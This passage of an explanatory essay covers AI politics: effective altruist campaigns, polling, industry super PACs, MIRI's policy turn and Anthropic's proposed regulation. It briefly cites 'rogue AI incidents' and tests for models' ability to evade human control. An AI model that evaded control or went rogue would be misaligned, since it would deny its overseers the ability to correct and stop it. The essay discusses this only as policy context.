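Flynn came second of nine, with about half as many votes as Andrea Salinas, a state legislator. Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire's Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022) calculated that campaigns and super PACs spent $1,217 for each of his votes and $101 for each of hers. Flynn had never tried to meet the mayor of Salem, the district's largest city, and had annoyed environmentalists by attacking efforts to protect the northern spotted owl. The source of the money dominated the headlines, according to OPB's *Andrea Salinas wins Democratic primary for new Oregon congressional district* (2022).

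*Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid* (2022), written by a supporter as the results came in, reported that Flynn had voted in only 2 of the previous 30 elections. A local Democratic organizer replied that the movement had missed an obvious warning in the federal donor records, which listed fewer than ten Oregonians outside Flynn's family among his donors but more than 750 contributions from Oregonians to Salinas. Flynn would probably have struggled whatever his views on existential risk.

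Supporters and critics disagreed about what Flynn's race meant for effective altruism. *Some potential lessons* found that opponents had attacked him over cryptocurrency and inexperience and had mostly ignored the movement, even though he was a vegan who had published on superintelligent AI. It estimated that more than 30 percent of American effective altruists could have a decent chance of reaching Congress if they devoted themselves to local politics. *EA Shouldn't Try to Exercise Direct Political Power* replied that cryptocurrency had been the easier target, and warned that opponents would have good reason to attack the movement itself if more effective altruists ran.

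The campaign offers better evidence for Yudkowsky's worry about reasoning. The betting market PredictIt gave Flynn and Salinas about a 50 percent chance each, and some supporters took this to mean the race would be very close, so a small donation might decide it. Even odds can also mean nobody knows who will win, and *Some potential lessons* judged that most of these supporters would have recognized this in another context. Supporters also expected Flynn to help pass a federal pandemic plan, though nobody had explained why Congress had not already funded it. Only 14 of the 101 new representatives in the previous Congress had been the main sponsor of a bill that passed.

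A reply to *The best $5,800 I've ever donated to pandemic prevention* (2022), a post urging people to donate to Carrick Flynn's campaign, warned that such appeals damage honest discussion because supporters have an incentive to praise a candidate in public and keep their doubts private. The campaign also angered potential allies. *To those who contributed to Carrick Flynn in Oregon CD 6* (2022) complained that Salinas's supporters had spent a lot to answer heavy advertising, some of it untrue, just before a tight general election. Salinas won that November.

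FTX went bankrupt the same month, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The collapse removed the movement's most generous political donor and made his motives look worse. *Protect Our Future's Crypto Politics* collects reporting on the other candidates he supported. The super PAC spent nearly $1 million to help one of them, Maxwell Frost of Florida, almost all of it after Frost announced a cryptocurrency advisory council. Donors who thought they were helping to prevent pandemics had reason to wonder whether the effort had also served Bankman-Fried's business.

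It is hard to tell how far the FTX scandal kept people out of politics. Jeff Kaufman, an effective altruist who gave to Flynn, writes in *Coming Around to Political Donations* (2026) that for several years he found no candidate compelling enough and did not go looking for one. He does not blame FTX for this. In the fall of 2025 his friends began discussing political donations more, and he gave to Bores, partly because Bores had already won a seat in the state legislature. He now plans to make political donations his main form of giving, since charities cannot give to candidates and rich donors face the same legal limits as he does.

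Others have drawn similar practical lessons. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* (2026) reports that employees of several safety and effective altruist organizations now give directly to candidates. These donations may attract less hostility than super PAC advertising, which the candidate cannot control. Daniel Eth's *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* notes that Public First, the super PAC network that favors stronger safeguards, chose one former Democratic and one former Republican member of Congress as its leaders. This bipartisan leadership is close to what the essay on second causes recommends, though it still involves the movement in elections.

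### The costs of staying out

Critics of abstention reply that opponents will not abstain. *Consider supporting Alex Bores* argued that if the industry defeated Bores, other politicians would learn that supporting AI regulation could end their careers. Bores lost his primary despite his supporters' efforts, but if they had stayed away, candidates would have had even less reason to expect help against industry money.

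*Politics is an EA blindspot* (2025) argues that when influential people avoid discussing politics in public, others take it less seriously, and research that depends on understanding politics does not get done. Effective altruists are left with a poor understanding of the US government, which the post considers probably the most important actor in every field they care about. The post still accepts that most of them may be right to stay nonpartisan. But silence about politics can make thinking less clear, not more, because people who never discuss a subject have no chance to correct their mistakes about it. The confusion over Flynn's chances of passing the pandemic plan may have come as much from inexperience as from partisan feeling.

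Some critics object that safety researchers avoided the left in particular. A reply to *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argued that people with safety concerns joined frontier companies and helped them race because they lacked the left's suspicion of the profit motive, and that in a left-wing coalition they might have opposed those companies from outside. The essay's author doubted this, answering that most employees at AI labs are fairly apolitical and enjoy the work, and that much of the left considers AI a scam. The safety movement's main claim is that AI may become too powerful to control, so an alliance with people who do not believe it is powerful would have been awkward.

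Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* supports part of that answer. It found that several left-wing magazines treated language models as little more than autocomplete, a view taken from academic critics such as the linguist Emily Bender. On that view, there is nothing to regulate except the hype. The article compares this with conservatives who once dismissed climate change because carbon dioxide makes up so little of the atmosphere. It also found left-wing politicians more alert than left-wing intellectuals. Senator Bernie Sanders was warning about AI's dangers, and Bores said voters now came to him worried about what AI could do.

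Both sides contributed to the distance between safety researchers and the left. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said of the left that whoever reaches a big problem first sets the terms of debate about it, and this applies equally to the researchers.

### What polls and votes show

So far, voters have not divided over AI the way they have over climate change. In June 2025, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats told the Pew Research Center that the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited. A poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favors regulation, found similar agreement on specific rules a year later, as Cawley (2026), in *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*, reported:

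| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% |
| Congress should address loss of control | 87% | 82% |
| No building until AI is controllable | 84% | 83% |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 72% | 72% |

People readily support AI safety when a question mentions no tradeoff, but the parties differ more when it does. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether slowing down was acceptable if the country might fall behind, and Donald Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead over China and other countries.

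Questions about who should manage AI also divide the parties. In 2025, 54 percent of Republicans but only 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI well, according to Pew figures in The Washington Times (2026). Many people were probably judging the president, a Republican. In an Annenberg survey, 73 percent of Democrats but only 8 percent of Republicans said Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. Any question that names two presidential candidates will produce a wide gap, but the 65-point gap on AI was smaller than the gaps of 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy.

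There are some early signs that concern about AI is becoming associated with one party. In a Fox News poll from late 2025, the share of voters who were very or extremely worried about AI had risen 7 points in two years, but 13 points among liberals. In September 2026, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* (2026) reported that Democrats had a significant advantage on the issue. Two weeks later, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which few people thought either party had an advantage. Rasmussen reported on voters and AP-NORC on all adults, which may explain some of the difference. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and by then he was publicly resisting calls to slow its development. If Republican voters come to see resisting a slowdown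 as their party's position, the agreement in the other polls could weaken quickly.

Congress has also voted across party lines on AI. In April 2025, the House voted 409 to 2 for the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. In May, House Republicans passed, without any Democratic votes, a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, then said she had not known about the ban and would have voted against the bill because of it. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to remove the ban. Senators were less united than the vote suggests, because a compromise had just collapsed and even Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter, voted to remove it.

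That September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit the most advanced AI systems for federal testing before release. Supporting it would commit both parties to more than the earlier votes had, since neither the Take It Down Act nor the removal of the ban imposed limits on frontier models.

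## The case for entering politics to limit regulation

Some investors and founders entered politics to stop rules like the one Hawley and Blumenthal proposed. They share the builders' belief that new technology does more good than new laws. But they think staying out of politics is no longer safe, because hostile or badly informed lawmakers could ruin the industry while its founders focus on their work.

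Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a large Silicon Valley venture capital firm, has made this case at length. In *Politics and the Future* (2023), co-founder Ben Horowitz announced that the firm would support political candidates for the first time. He called its partners nonpartisan, one-issue voters who would back anyone in favor of an "optimistic technology-enabled future" and oppose anyone who wanted to "choke off important technologies."

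Horowitz and his co-founder, Marc Andreessen, expanded on this in *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024). They called bad government policy the biggest threat to "Little Tech", their name for startups. They promised to work in good faith with politicians who had concerns about the technology but wanted to be supportive.

Later that month Andreessen and Horowitz both endorsed Donald Trump, who had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. According to Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024), Andreessen feared that officials would classify whole areas of mathematics to control AI, and said he could not tolerate the idea of linear algebra becoming a state secret. People who vote on a single issue can stay nonpartisan only while both parties offer candidates they can accept on that issue.

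The firm argues that AI could make life far better for everyone, but that bad rules can destroy an industry before it delivers those benefits. It says that large companies have lobbyists to shape the rules and startups do not. It also argues that differing state laws multiply the cost of complying, and that China will take the lead in AI if such costs slow American companies.

### AI's benefits and the nuclear comparison

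Horowitz wrote that AI could give everyone an unprecedented quality of life. His most specific example was medicine, where he expected AI to change how doctors diagnose and treat disease. He warned that a regulatory system designed for industrial-era technology could harm far more people than it saved. If regulators delay a useful treatment by five years, patients die waiting for it, and few people blame the regulators.

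Large benefits do not determine how strict the rules should be. A system that can design new drugs may also help someone design a biological weapon, so people who expect more powerful AI should expect greater risks as well as greater benefits. Horowitz's example is also a better argument for approving medical uses quickly than for exempting general-purpose models from safety tests.

Horowitz cited nuclear power as an example of misguided and politicized regulation, which he wrote can kill an industry and make climate change much worse. He contrasted it with the Internet rules of the 1990s, which he thought had protected consumers while letting companies thrive. He gave no figures for either example.

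The nuclear comparison is partly right. American regulators changed safety requirements while reactors were under construction, which caused expensive redesigns and delays, and utilities burned more coal and gas than they would have with more reactors. But utilities were already canceling reactor orders in the mid-1970s, before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident led to stricter rules. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected, and high interest rates made reactors expensive to finance. France, where a state-owned utility ran the program, built dozens of reactors in the same period, so heavy government involvement did not always stop reactors from being built.

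Nuclear power's history can also support the case for early safety rules. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned many people against reactors, and better precautions might have preserved public support. Something similar may be happening with AI. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, argue that a series of rogue AI incidents and the resulting backlash made it untenable to call for overriding state AI laws without an equivalent federal standard to replace them.

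### Who speaks for startups

Andreessen and Horowitz accuse large companies of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established firms and that new rivals cannot afford to follow. They think this happens partly because startups do not show up in Washington.

Gaurab Bansal's FedScoop article *AI's future depends on who's at the table* offers some evidence that startups are absent from AI policymaking. Bansal runs Responsible Innovation Labs, a nonprofit coalition of founders and investors. In 2022, lobbying cost the five technology companies most active in Washington $76 million in total. More than 80 percent of the corporate speakers at a series of Senate forums on AI came from big technology companies and other large enterprises. None of the 22 members of the Department of Homeland Security's AI safety board came from a startup.

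A venture capital firm does not necessarily speak for startups. Their interests overlap because the firm makes money when its startups succeed. It can also pay for lobbyists that a ten-person company cannot. But the Little Tech Agenda complains that regulators stop large companies from buying startups. Such sales pay founders and investors well, and they also make the large companies larger, which seems at odds with protecting competition. Tech Policy Press' *The Little Tech Agenda Is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* argues that the firm opposes consumer protection because enforcement could hurt its portfolio.

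The firm has also worked with the kind of company it warns about. Four months after accusing incumbents of wanting to "strangle startup competition in the cradle," it issued a joint statement with Microsoft, one of the largest. *AI for startups* (2024) favored "market-based approaches" to AI safety and cited the Little Tech Agenda. Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, tells state lawmakers he represents little tech, but he was once head of global policy development at Facebook, Pluribus News reported.

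Bansal makes a different case for startups. The founders he talks to want clear rules and a fair chance to compete, and he says people can want to innovate without asking permission and still accept some guardrails. He too relies on the founders he happens to meet, and those who join a coalition for responsible innovation are probably friendlier to rules than most.

Lawmakers can also write rules that exempt most startups. SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz ran a campaign against it full of misleading and false claims, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics*. But many startups build on open models, which larger developers release for anyone to download and modify. In the firm's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, the investor Martin Casado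 argues that uncertainty about regulation discourages these releases and pushes American builders toward Chinese models. A law could therefore hurt startups it does not cover, if it actually makes developers withhold their models.

### State laws and competition with China

Perault (2025), in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, explains why differing state laws might hurt small companies most. A large company may have hundreds of lawyers and can assign some to each new law. Some startups have no full-time lawyer and would have to take engineers off other work to change their product for one state. Perault's hypothetical example is a messaging app that must work differently in Florida and California. He wants Congress to make any rules about how developers design and build models, and states to enforce their existing laws on matters such as fraud and civil rights.

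How much this costs depends on how much state laws differ. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, brought the RAISE Act, the state's main AI law, closer to California's before she signed it, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). a16z's *Who Regulates AI?* also warns that a single large state could end up setting the rules for the whole country. That may be unfair to voters in the other 49 states, but it would leave companies with one standard to meet, so the warning partly conflicts with the firm's objection to differing state laws.

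Perault's argument about China relies on DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose powerful, cheap model surprised American developers in January 2025. He warns that if American companies spend too much complying with state laws, users will get their AI from abroad. He adds that Texas and California did not set American policy in the space race.

DeepSeek is weak evidence that regulation slows American AI companies. It caught up when no American state was enforcing a law on how companies build frontier models, so such laws cannot have slowed its American rivals. The argument has to be about future rules, which could vary widely. Publishing safety test results would take a frontier company some staff time, while a ban on training larger models could end its lead. Perault does not estimate how much either would delay a company.

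### Regulating use instead of development

In January 2025, the firm's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) proposed, as a general principle for AI law, that governments should punish people who use AI to do harm and not regulate how models are developed. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not regulate how companies make hammers. Similarly, prosecutors can already charge someone who uses AI to commit fraud, and Perault would give them technical training to build such cases. He thinks rules on development would burden startups without making criminals easier to catch.

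This works well for crimes like fraud, where there is someone to catch and the damage is limited. It does much less about the dangers that worry safety researchers most. Thieves could steal a dangerous model before its release, or its developer could lose control of it during testing, without any customer having misused it. Perault's history is also selective. Governments regulate how companies design and test aircraft, cars and medicines, partly because punishing someone afterwards cannot undo deaths.

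a16z later accepted part of this objection. The firm's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* suggests that a federal office could test models for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to help with biological or nuclear attacks or to evade human control. Testing whether a model can evade control requires examining the model as well as its users.

But the roadmap does not propose making companies submit to these tests before release, or explain what should happen if a model does badly, including when the government could stop it. It would also require developers of the more powerful base models to publish some basic facts, such as who built the model, when it came out, what it is for and which languages it supports, but not safety test results.

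### Loeber's plea for technologists to run

Andreessen and Horowitz mostly want to influence politicians, but others want technologists to hold office themselves. In January 2026, John Loeber's *A Plea for Silicon Valley to Enter Politics* urged successful technologists to run for every level of office, especially governor of California. He said they had avoided politics because they had companies to run, it pays badly, and it means having "all kinds of people mad at you all the time."

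Technologists had donated to career politicians instead of entering politics themselves, and Loeber thought this had failed. His example was Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress. Loeber wrote that Khanna had shown the industry could not trust him, but did not say what Khanna had done. He concluded that technologists could not pay someone else to do the job.

One reader replied that technology billionaires were already running a shadow government and had no reason to want the scrutiny that comes with office. Loeber answered that lobbying wins do not last, because opponents can lobby for the opposite a year later, and that real change comes from building public agreement. This is a good reason to doubt the value of lobbying alone, though what elected officials achieve can also be reversed.

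Loeber's main fear was that California would "loot" Silicon Valley in the next downturn, which he expected it to do. The state was running a deficit even though its tax revenue had roughly doubled in ten years. He saw a proposed tax on billionaires, due for a vote that November, as an early sign. By his figures, personal income tax supplies about 45 percent of the state's tax revenue, and the top 1 percent of earners pay 35 to 50 percent of that, so about 16 to 23 percent of the state's tax revenue depends on people who can easily move. He thought that as they left, the state would tax the next-richest group, who would leave too. This would break up the world's densest community of AI researchers and could end the United States' lead over China.

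He also predicted that politicians with national ambitions would campaign on "reining in AI." But most of his essay concerns taxes and public spending, which technologists would not obviously handle better than other people. Another reader pointed out that running a company well does not prepare someone to manage public budgets and union contracts.

Loeber is wrong that no member of Congress, senator or governor has ever come out of Silicon Valley's technology industry. Ed Zschau founded a computer products company there in 1968 and represented the heart of Silicon Valley in the House from 1983 to 1987. He also ran for the Senate, with the support of Hewlett-Packard co-founder David Packard, and narrowly lost.

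Zschau is also an awkward example for Loeber because one of his biggest political successes came before he held office. As a businessman, he helped draft a 1978 law that cut the top capital gains tax rate from about 50 percent to 28 percent and opened the way for billions of dollars in venture capital, according to Princeton Info.

Technology executives have also used their money to replace a congressman. Zschau's successor, Ernie Konnyu, lost many executives' support after several controversies over his treatment of women. The Los Angeles Times reported in *High-Tech Republicans Mobilize to Oust Conservative GOP Congressman Konnyu* that they backed Tom Campbell, a Stanford economist and law professor who raised much of his money from venture capitalists. Campbell won the seat in 1988.

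Still, Loeber is right that few people from the industry have held office. In 2000, Jim Cunneen, a former manager at a chip equipment company who was running for Congress, said he was the only California legislator who had ever worked for a Silicon Valley high-tech manufacturer, according to National Journal. Reluctance to run is only part of the reason. Meg Whitman, a former head of eBay, lost a race for governor in 2010, and Carly Fiorina, a former head of Hewlett-Packard, lost a race for the Senate.

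### Leading the Future

The largest attempt to act on the case for lighter regulation began in August 2025 with the launch of Leading the Future, a political network with more than $100 million in commitments. In its launch announcement, reprinted by Georgia CEO as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the network promised to elect "pro-innovation candidates" from both parties and to oppose policies that unduly constrain or delay AI development. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. It planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

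Its main goal is a single national framework for AI in place of stricter state rules, but it does not oppose every state law. According to CNBC, it supported the final version of New York's RAISE Act, after Hochul had weakened the reporting requirements and penalties. It still spent heavily against Alex Bores, who had pushed for the stronger version.

The founders copied much of the plan from Fairshake, a super PAC network that the cryptocurrency industry used to spend about $135 million on the 2024 elections. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, had been Fairshake's spokesman and media strategist. A person familiar with Fairshake, quoted in the New Yorker and later in Transformer, described its approach as helping politicians who supported crypto and tearing apart those who did not. Many of Fairshake's advertisements attacked a candidate's character or record without mentioning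 crypto, because most voters did not care about crypto and the aim was to make politicians fear for their seats.

Fairshake also gave smaller sums to many candidates who were going to win anyway. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), this rewarded friendly politicians and let the network boast of a high success rate. That rate could make other politicians worry that the network would target them next.

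Leading the Future also adopted Fairshake's division by party. Its affiliate Think Big supports Democrats and its affiliate American Mission supports Republicans, so the network can back allies in both parties' primaries. A nonprofit arm, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns and does not have to name its donors. Moore (2025) noted in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* that the network also planned to grade politicians on scorecards, as a project founded by the crypto exchange Coinbase had done.

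Most of the money the network has disclosed came from very few people. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz and $25 million from the Brockmans, out of about $81 million. Greg Brockman helps run one of the world's largest AI companies, so the network is hard to describe as representing startups.

Crypto's strategy also had a weakness that Leading the Future inherited. A group that judges candidates on one issue will sooner or later attack someone its own donors want to keep in office. Conway, a major Democratic donor, had given $500,000 to Fairshake but broke with it in 2024, after it bought $12 million of advertisements to help unseat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator. He gave $500,000 to Leading the Future in 2025, and by October 2026 he regretted that donation too, according to an aide quoted by Hashim and Irwin.

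## The case for entering politics to win binding rules

Other people in the industry entered politics to get more regulation, including of their own companies. They mostly agree with Andreessen and Horowitz that AI could do enormous good, but they doubt that competing companies will take enough care voluntarily, because a company that spends more on safety than its rivals may fall behind.

Amodei made this argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expected competition to make it increasingly hard for companies to work on the risk that AI systems escape human control. "I believe the only solution is legislation," he wrote, as quoted by Glenn Lockwood.

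### Why a company might ask for rules

Suppose two AI companies must each decide whether to spend money on safety. The table shows what one of them earns, depending on what its rival does.

| | Rival spends | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Company spends | 10 | 4 |
| Company skips | 12 | 6 |

Skipping earns the company 12 instead of 10 if the rival spends, and 6 instead of 4 if the rival skips. Skipping earns 2 more either way, so both companies skip and earn 6 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had spent. Promising each other to spend doesn't solve the problem, because each company still gains 2 by breaking the promise.

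A law can change this by fining companies that skip. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that the government detects the violation. Once it exceeds 2, spending earns more than skipping whatever the rival does. With a fine of 10 and a 25 percent chance of detection, the expected penalty is 2.5. Skipping then earns 9.5 against a rival that spends and 3.5 against one that skips, compared with 10 and 4 for spending. If inspectors catch only one violation in ten, the expected penalty falls to 1, and both companies go back to skipping.

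This is why people who want binding rules care so much about audits, which raise the chance of detection. It is also a reason to tie fines to revenue. If the market and every number in the table grew tenfold, the gain from skipping would rise from 2 to 20, and the old fine would no longer deter anyone.

The example assumes that safety spending brings a company no commercial advantage. Amodei accepts that research on steering models has some commercial benefits, and if those were worth more than 2, companies would fund it without a law. Real companies also compete for years, so one that cheats may face retaliation later. That threat is weak if companies cannot see what their rivals spend, or if they think the next model will decide who wins.

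The law also has to apply to both companies. If the rival is abroad and skips regardless, an effective law lowers the domestic company's earnings from 6 to 4. Perault's warning about Chinese competitors is a version of this problem. One response is to slow the foreign rival with export controls, as Amodei proposes. Another is an international agreement.

### MIRI's turn to policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, chose to pursue an international agreement. It originally wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

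For years MIRI had little hope of an international agreement to stop dangerous AI projects. It thought an agreement would obviously be hard to pass and enforce, and it put more hope in alignment research, even though that was going slowly. By the end of 2020, it considered a major research effort begun in 2017 largely a failure.

MIRI changed its priorities in 2023. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, were more impressive than some of its researchers had expected, which suggested they had less time. The public and policymakers also took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs became the magazine's most-visited page for a week. At a Senate forum on AI, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking attendees how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

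MIRI's new aim was for the major governments to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. If governments would not agree to that, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop a dangerous project later. It still thought such efforts very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any other plan it knew of. So MIRI entered politics because it had become more pessimistic about research and more hopeful about governments.

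Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, dissented in a footnote to the announcement. She agreed that a push on policy could help in the short term, but thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run. She wanted more technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards. She also thought that influencing decision-makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus on the risks were more promising than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

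Her caution about regulation was largely justified. By the summer of 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed transparency laws for frontier developers, but Congress had passed no comparable law and there was no international agreement to halt AI development. Still, the state laws went further than many people would have predicted in 2023, and her proposed work on standards would have been useful to the legislators who wrote them.

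### Ideas and their champions

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a small group that lobbied Congress for safety legislation, and thought the whole safety movement was doing too little advocacy. He argued in 2025 that a good technical idea can spread by itself because developers want their systems to work well, while a good policy idea has opponents and competes with thousands of others for attention. He described the value of the movement's policy work as roughly the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of its advocacy, so even excellent ideas achieve nothing if nobody promotes them.

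Green-Lowe illustrated the problem with a congressional staffer who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas, leaving 500 hours for technology and telecommunications. Dividing those hours among 20 topics leaves 25 for AI, or one hour for each of 25 AI proposals. Because of interruptions, he thought the staffer might have only 20 or 30 minutes for each, too little for someone without technical training to understand an average proposal. An advocate therefore has to visit repeatedly and explain the idea in person.

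Green-Lowe counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on AI governance in the United States, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. He drew the figures from organizations' websites and LinkedIn profiles. He compared the imbalance to a building site with more surveyors than carpenters. A surveyor makes many carpenters more productive, but adds little if there is only one carpenter to help.

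His count depends on judgments about job titles, and he withheld the list to protect people's privacy. He also left out his own ten employees because he expected them to lose their jobs. Counting all of them as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1 to 1, which would still support his point if advocates mainly need more colleagues. But the formula also gives a reason to avoid careless advocacy, since a powerful campaign for a harmful law makes things worse.

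Green-Lowe was raising money for his own group when he wrote, so he had an interest in the conclusion. The group still lost its funding. He blamed donors for relying too heavily on one person's loss of interest, and said they seemed to have no formal criteria for making grants.

Others have since repeated his case. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites the 3.6 to 1 ratio and notes that only one of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI used the word "takeover". It also reports that in 2023 industry met with the European Commission about AI seven times as often as civil society did. These numbers show how rarely officials hear about loss of control, but they don't show whether officials would act if they heard about it more often.

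The defeat of the federal ban on state AI laws in 2025 shows how research and advocacy can work together. Days before the vote, Cruz offered Blackburn a compromise that would shorten the ban to five years and make exceptions for laws protecting children. Opponents gathered more than a hundred signatures from children's safety groups. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, quickly analyzed the text and found that the exceptions would not protect children in the way Blackburn had believed. She abandoned the compromise. Getting the analysis to the right senator in time required people who were following the negotiations.

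Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *Tech policy is only frustrating 90% of the time*, give a more modest argument for taking part. The two Princeton computer scientists wrote that most of their dealings with policymakers had no effect they could see, but that when they did make a difference, it was much bigger than anything they could accomplish through academic work. The 90 percent in the title is not a measurement, but if it were, the successful tenth would have to be worth more than ten times as much as academic work taking the same time for policy work to be the better use of their time.

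They also answer the common complaint that officials know too little about technology. Politicians delegate the details of legislation to staff, many of whom are experts, and agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission employ technologists, though not enough of them. Policy also does not have to keep up with every new model, because laws against deception and discrimination apply whatever technology a company uses. This last argument works best for familiar harms and is weaker for a risk such as loss of control, which existing law may not cover.

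Technical experts can advise lawmakers on what to leave out of a law, as Kapoor did when he testified to the New Jersey Assembly about four bills on deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings). He recommended gathering better evidence of the harm and helping people prove that genuine media is real, and he warned against relying on limits to who can get powerful AI. He and Narayanan have also argued against specific proposals to regulate AI, so expert engagement will not always produce stricter rules.

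### Anthropic's reasons for engaging

Anthropic's position has become more demanding over time. Amodei (October 2025) wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that managing AI's effects on society should be a matter of "policy over politics". He preferred one national standard but thought AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress, so Anthropic had supported SB 53, the California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures.

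At first Anthropic asked mainly for transparency because, in 2023 and 2024, nobody knew exactly how the risks would appear or how to test for them. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls the danger of writing a law that created useless paperwork and missed the real problems. He had seen this in Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, where requirements that turned out to matter little could take up nearly all the compliance work. A law is much harder to revise than a company's policy.

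By June 2026, he thought the risks were clear enough to justify binding rules. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. He now wanted the government to treat frontier models somewhat like airplanes. It would require tests and have the power to block or reverse a release that did not meet high safety standards.

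The evidence is stronger for some of Amodei's proposals than for others. Mythos showed that models can be dangerous tools for hackers. But he wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI autonomy might not be far behind. His earlier worry about writing rules too soon still applies to those risks.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) partly addresses this by letting each developer write its own safety procedures, which it would have to publish and follow. The rules would apply to developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Those companies would test their models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. Within six months of the law taking effect,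 each company would have to start working regularly with at least one independent evaluator, who could publish criticism of its risk reports.

Several of the framework's details fit the two-company example. Independent evaluators make it easier to detect a company that skips safety work, and penalties would rise with its worldwide revenue and with repeated violations. Unlike Ball's plan for private certifiers, the framework would not give companies immunity from lawsuits in return for following the rules. It also opposes federal preemption of state AI safety laws unless Congress passes something at least as strong.

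The framework is less definite about blocking releases. It offers several options and suggests that governments could start with a lighter version. Under one option, an agency could act only on specific violations, such as an independent evaluator's finding of a significant risk of catastrophe, and would have to ask a court to impose the remedy. That would make political abuse harder but might delay an urgent decision, so the framework suggests temporary orders when a catastrophe is imminent.

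Companies that ask for regulation do not all want the same kind. OpenAI's own proposal, published eight days earlier, would not let the evaluator block a model's release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). In the two-company example, evaluation without a penalty changes nothing unless bad publicity costs a company more than it saves by skipping.

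### Money with conditions

Four months after Amodei wrote of "policy over politics", Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the center of the Public First network. Anthropic (2026) said that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while governments wrote AI policy, and that opponents of safeguards had far more money. Public First Action would promote transparency, export controls on AI chips, and rules aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic denied that these policies were partisan or for its own benefit.

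Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that Anthropic had restricted its donation so that it could not be used to influence federal elections. Many news organizations had assumed the money would pay for election advertising. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the donation complied with the ban on political contributions by federal contractors. The company had a $200 million agreement with the Defense Department, though the two later fell out.

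In July, when Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million, it said that neither gift could go toward electing or defeating candidates at any level of government. The money can still have political effects. Public First Action ran an advertisement praising Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey congressman, and asking voters to call and urge him to support AI safeguards. Transformer noted that tax law does not necessarily count this as campaigning, because the advertisement did not tell people how to vote.

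Anthropic's restricted $40 million may also give Public First Action more room to campaign with other donors' money. Under the usual reading of tax law, a social welfare group must spend less than half its money on campaigning. If the group spends the $40 million on public education, it could spend nearly as much from other donors on elections. It would first have to raise that money, and Transformer could not find out how much of the group's funding was unrestricted.

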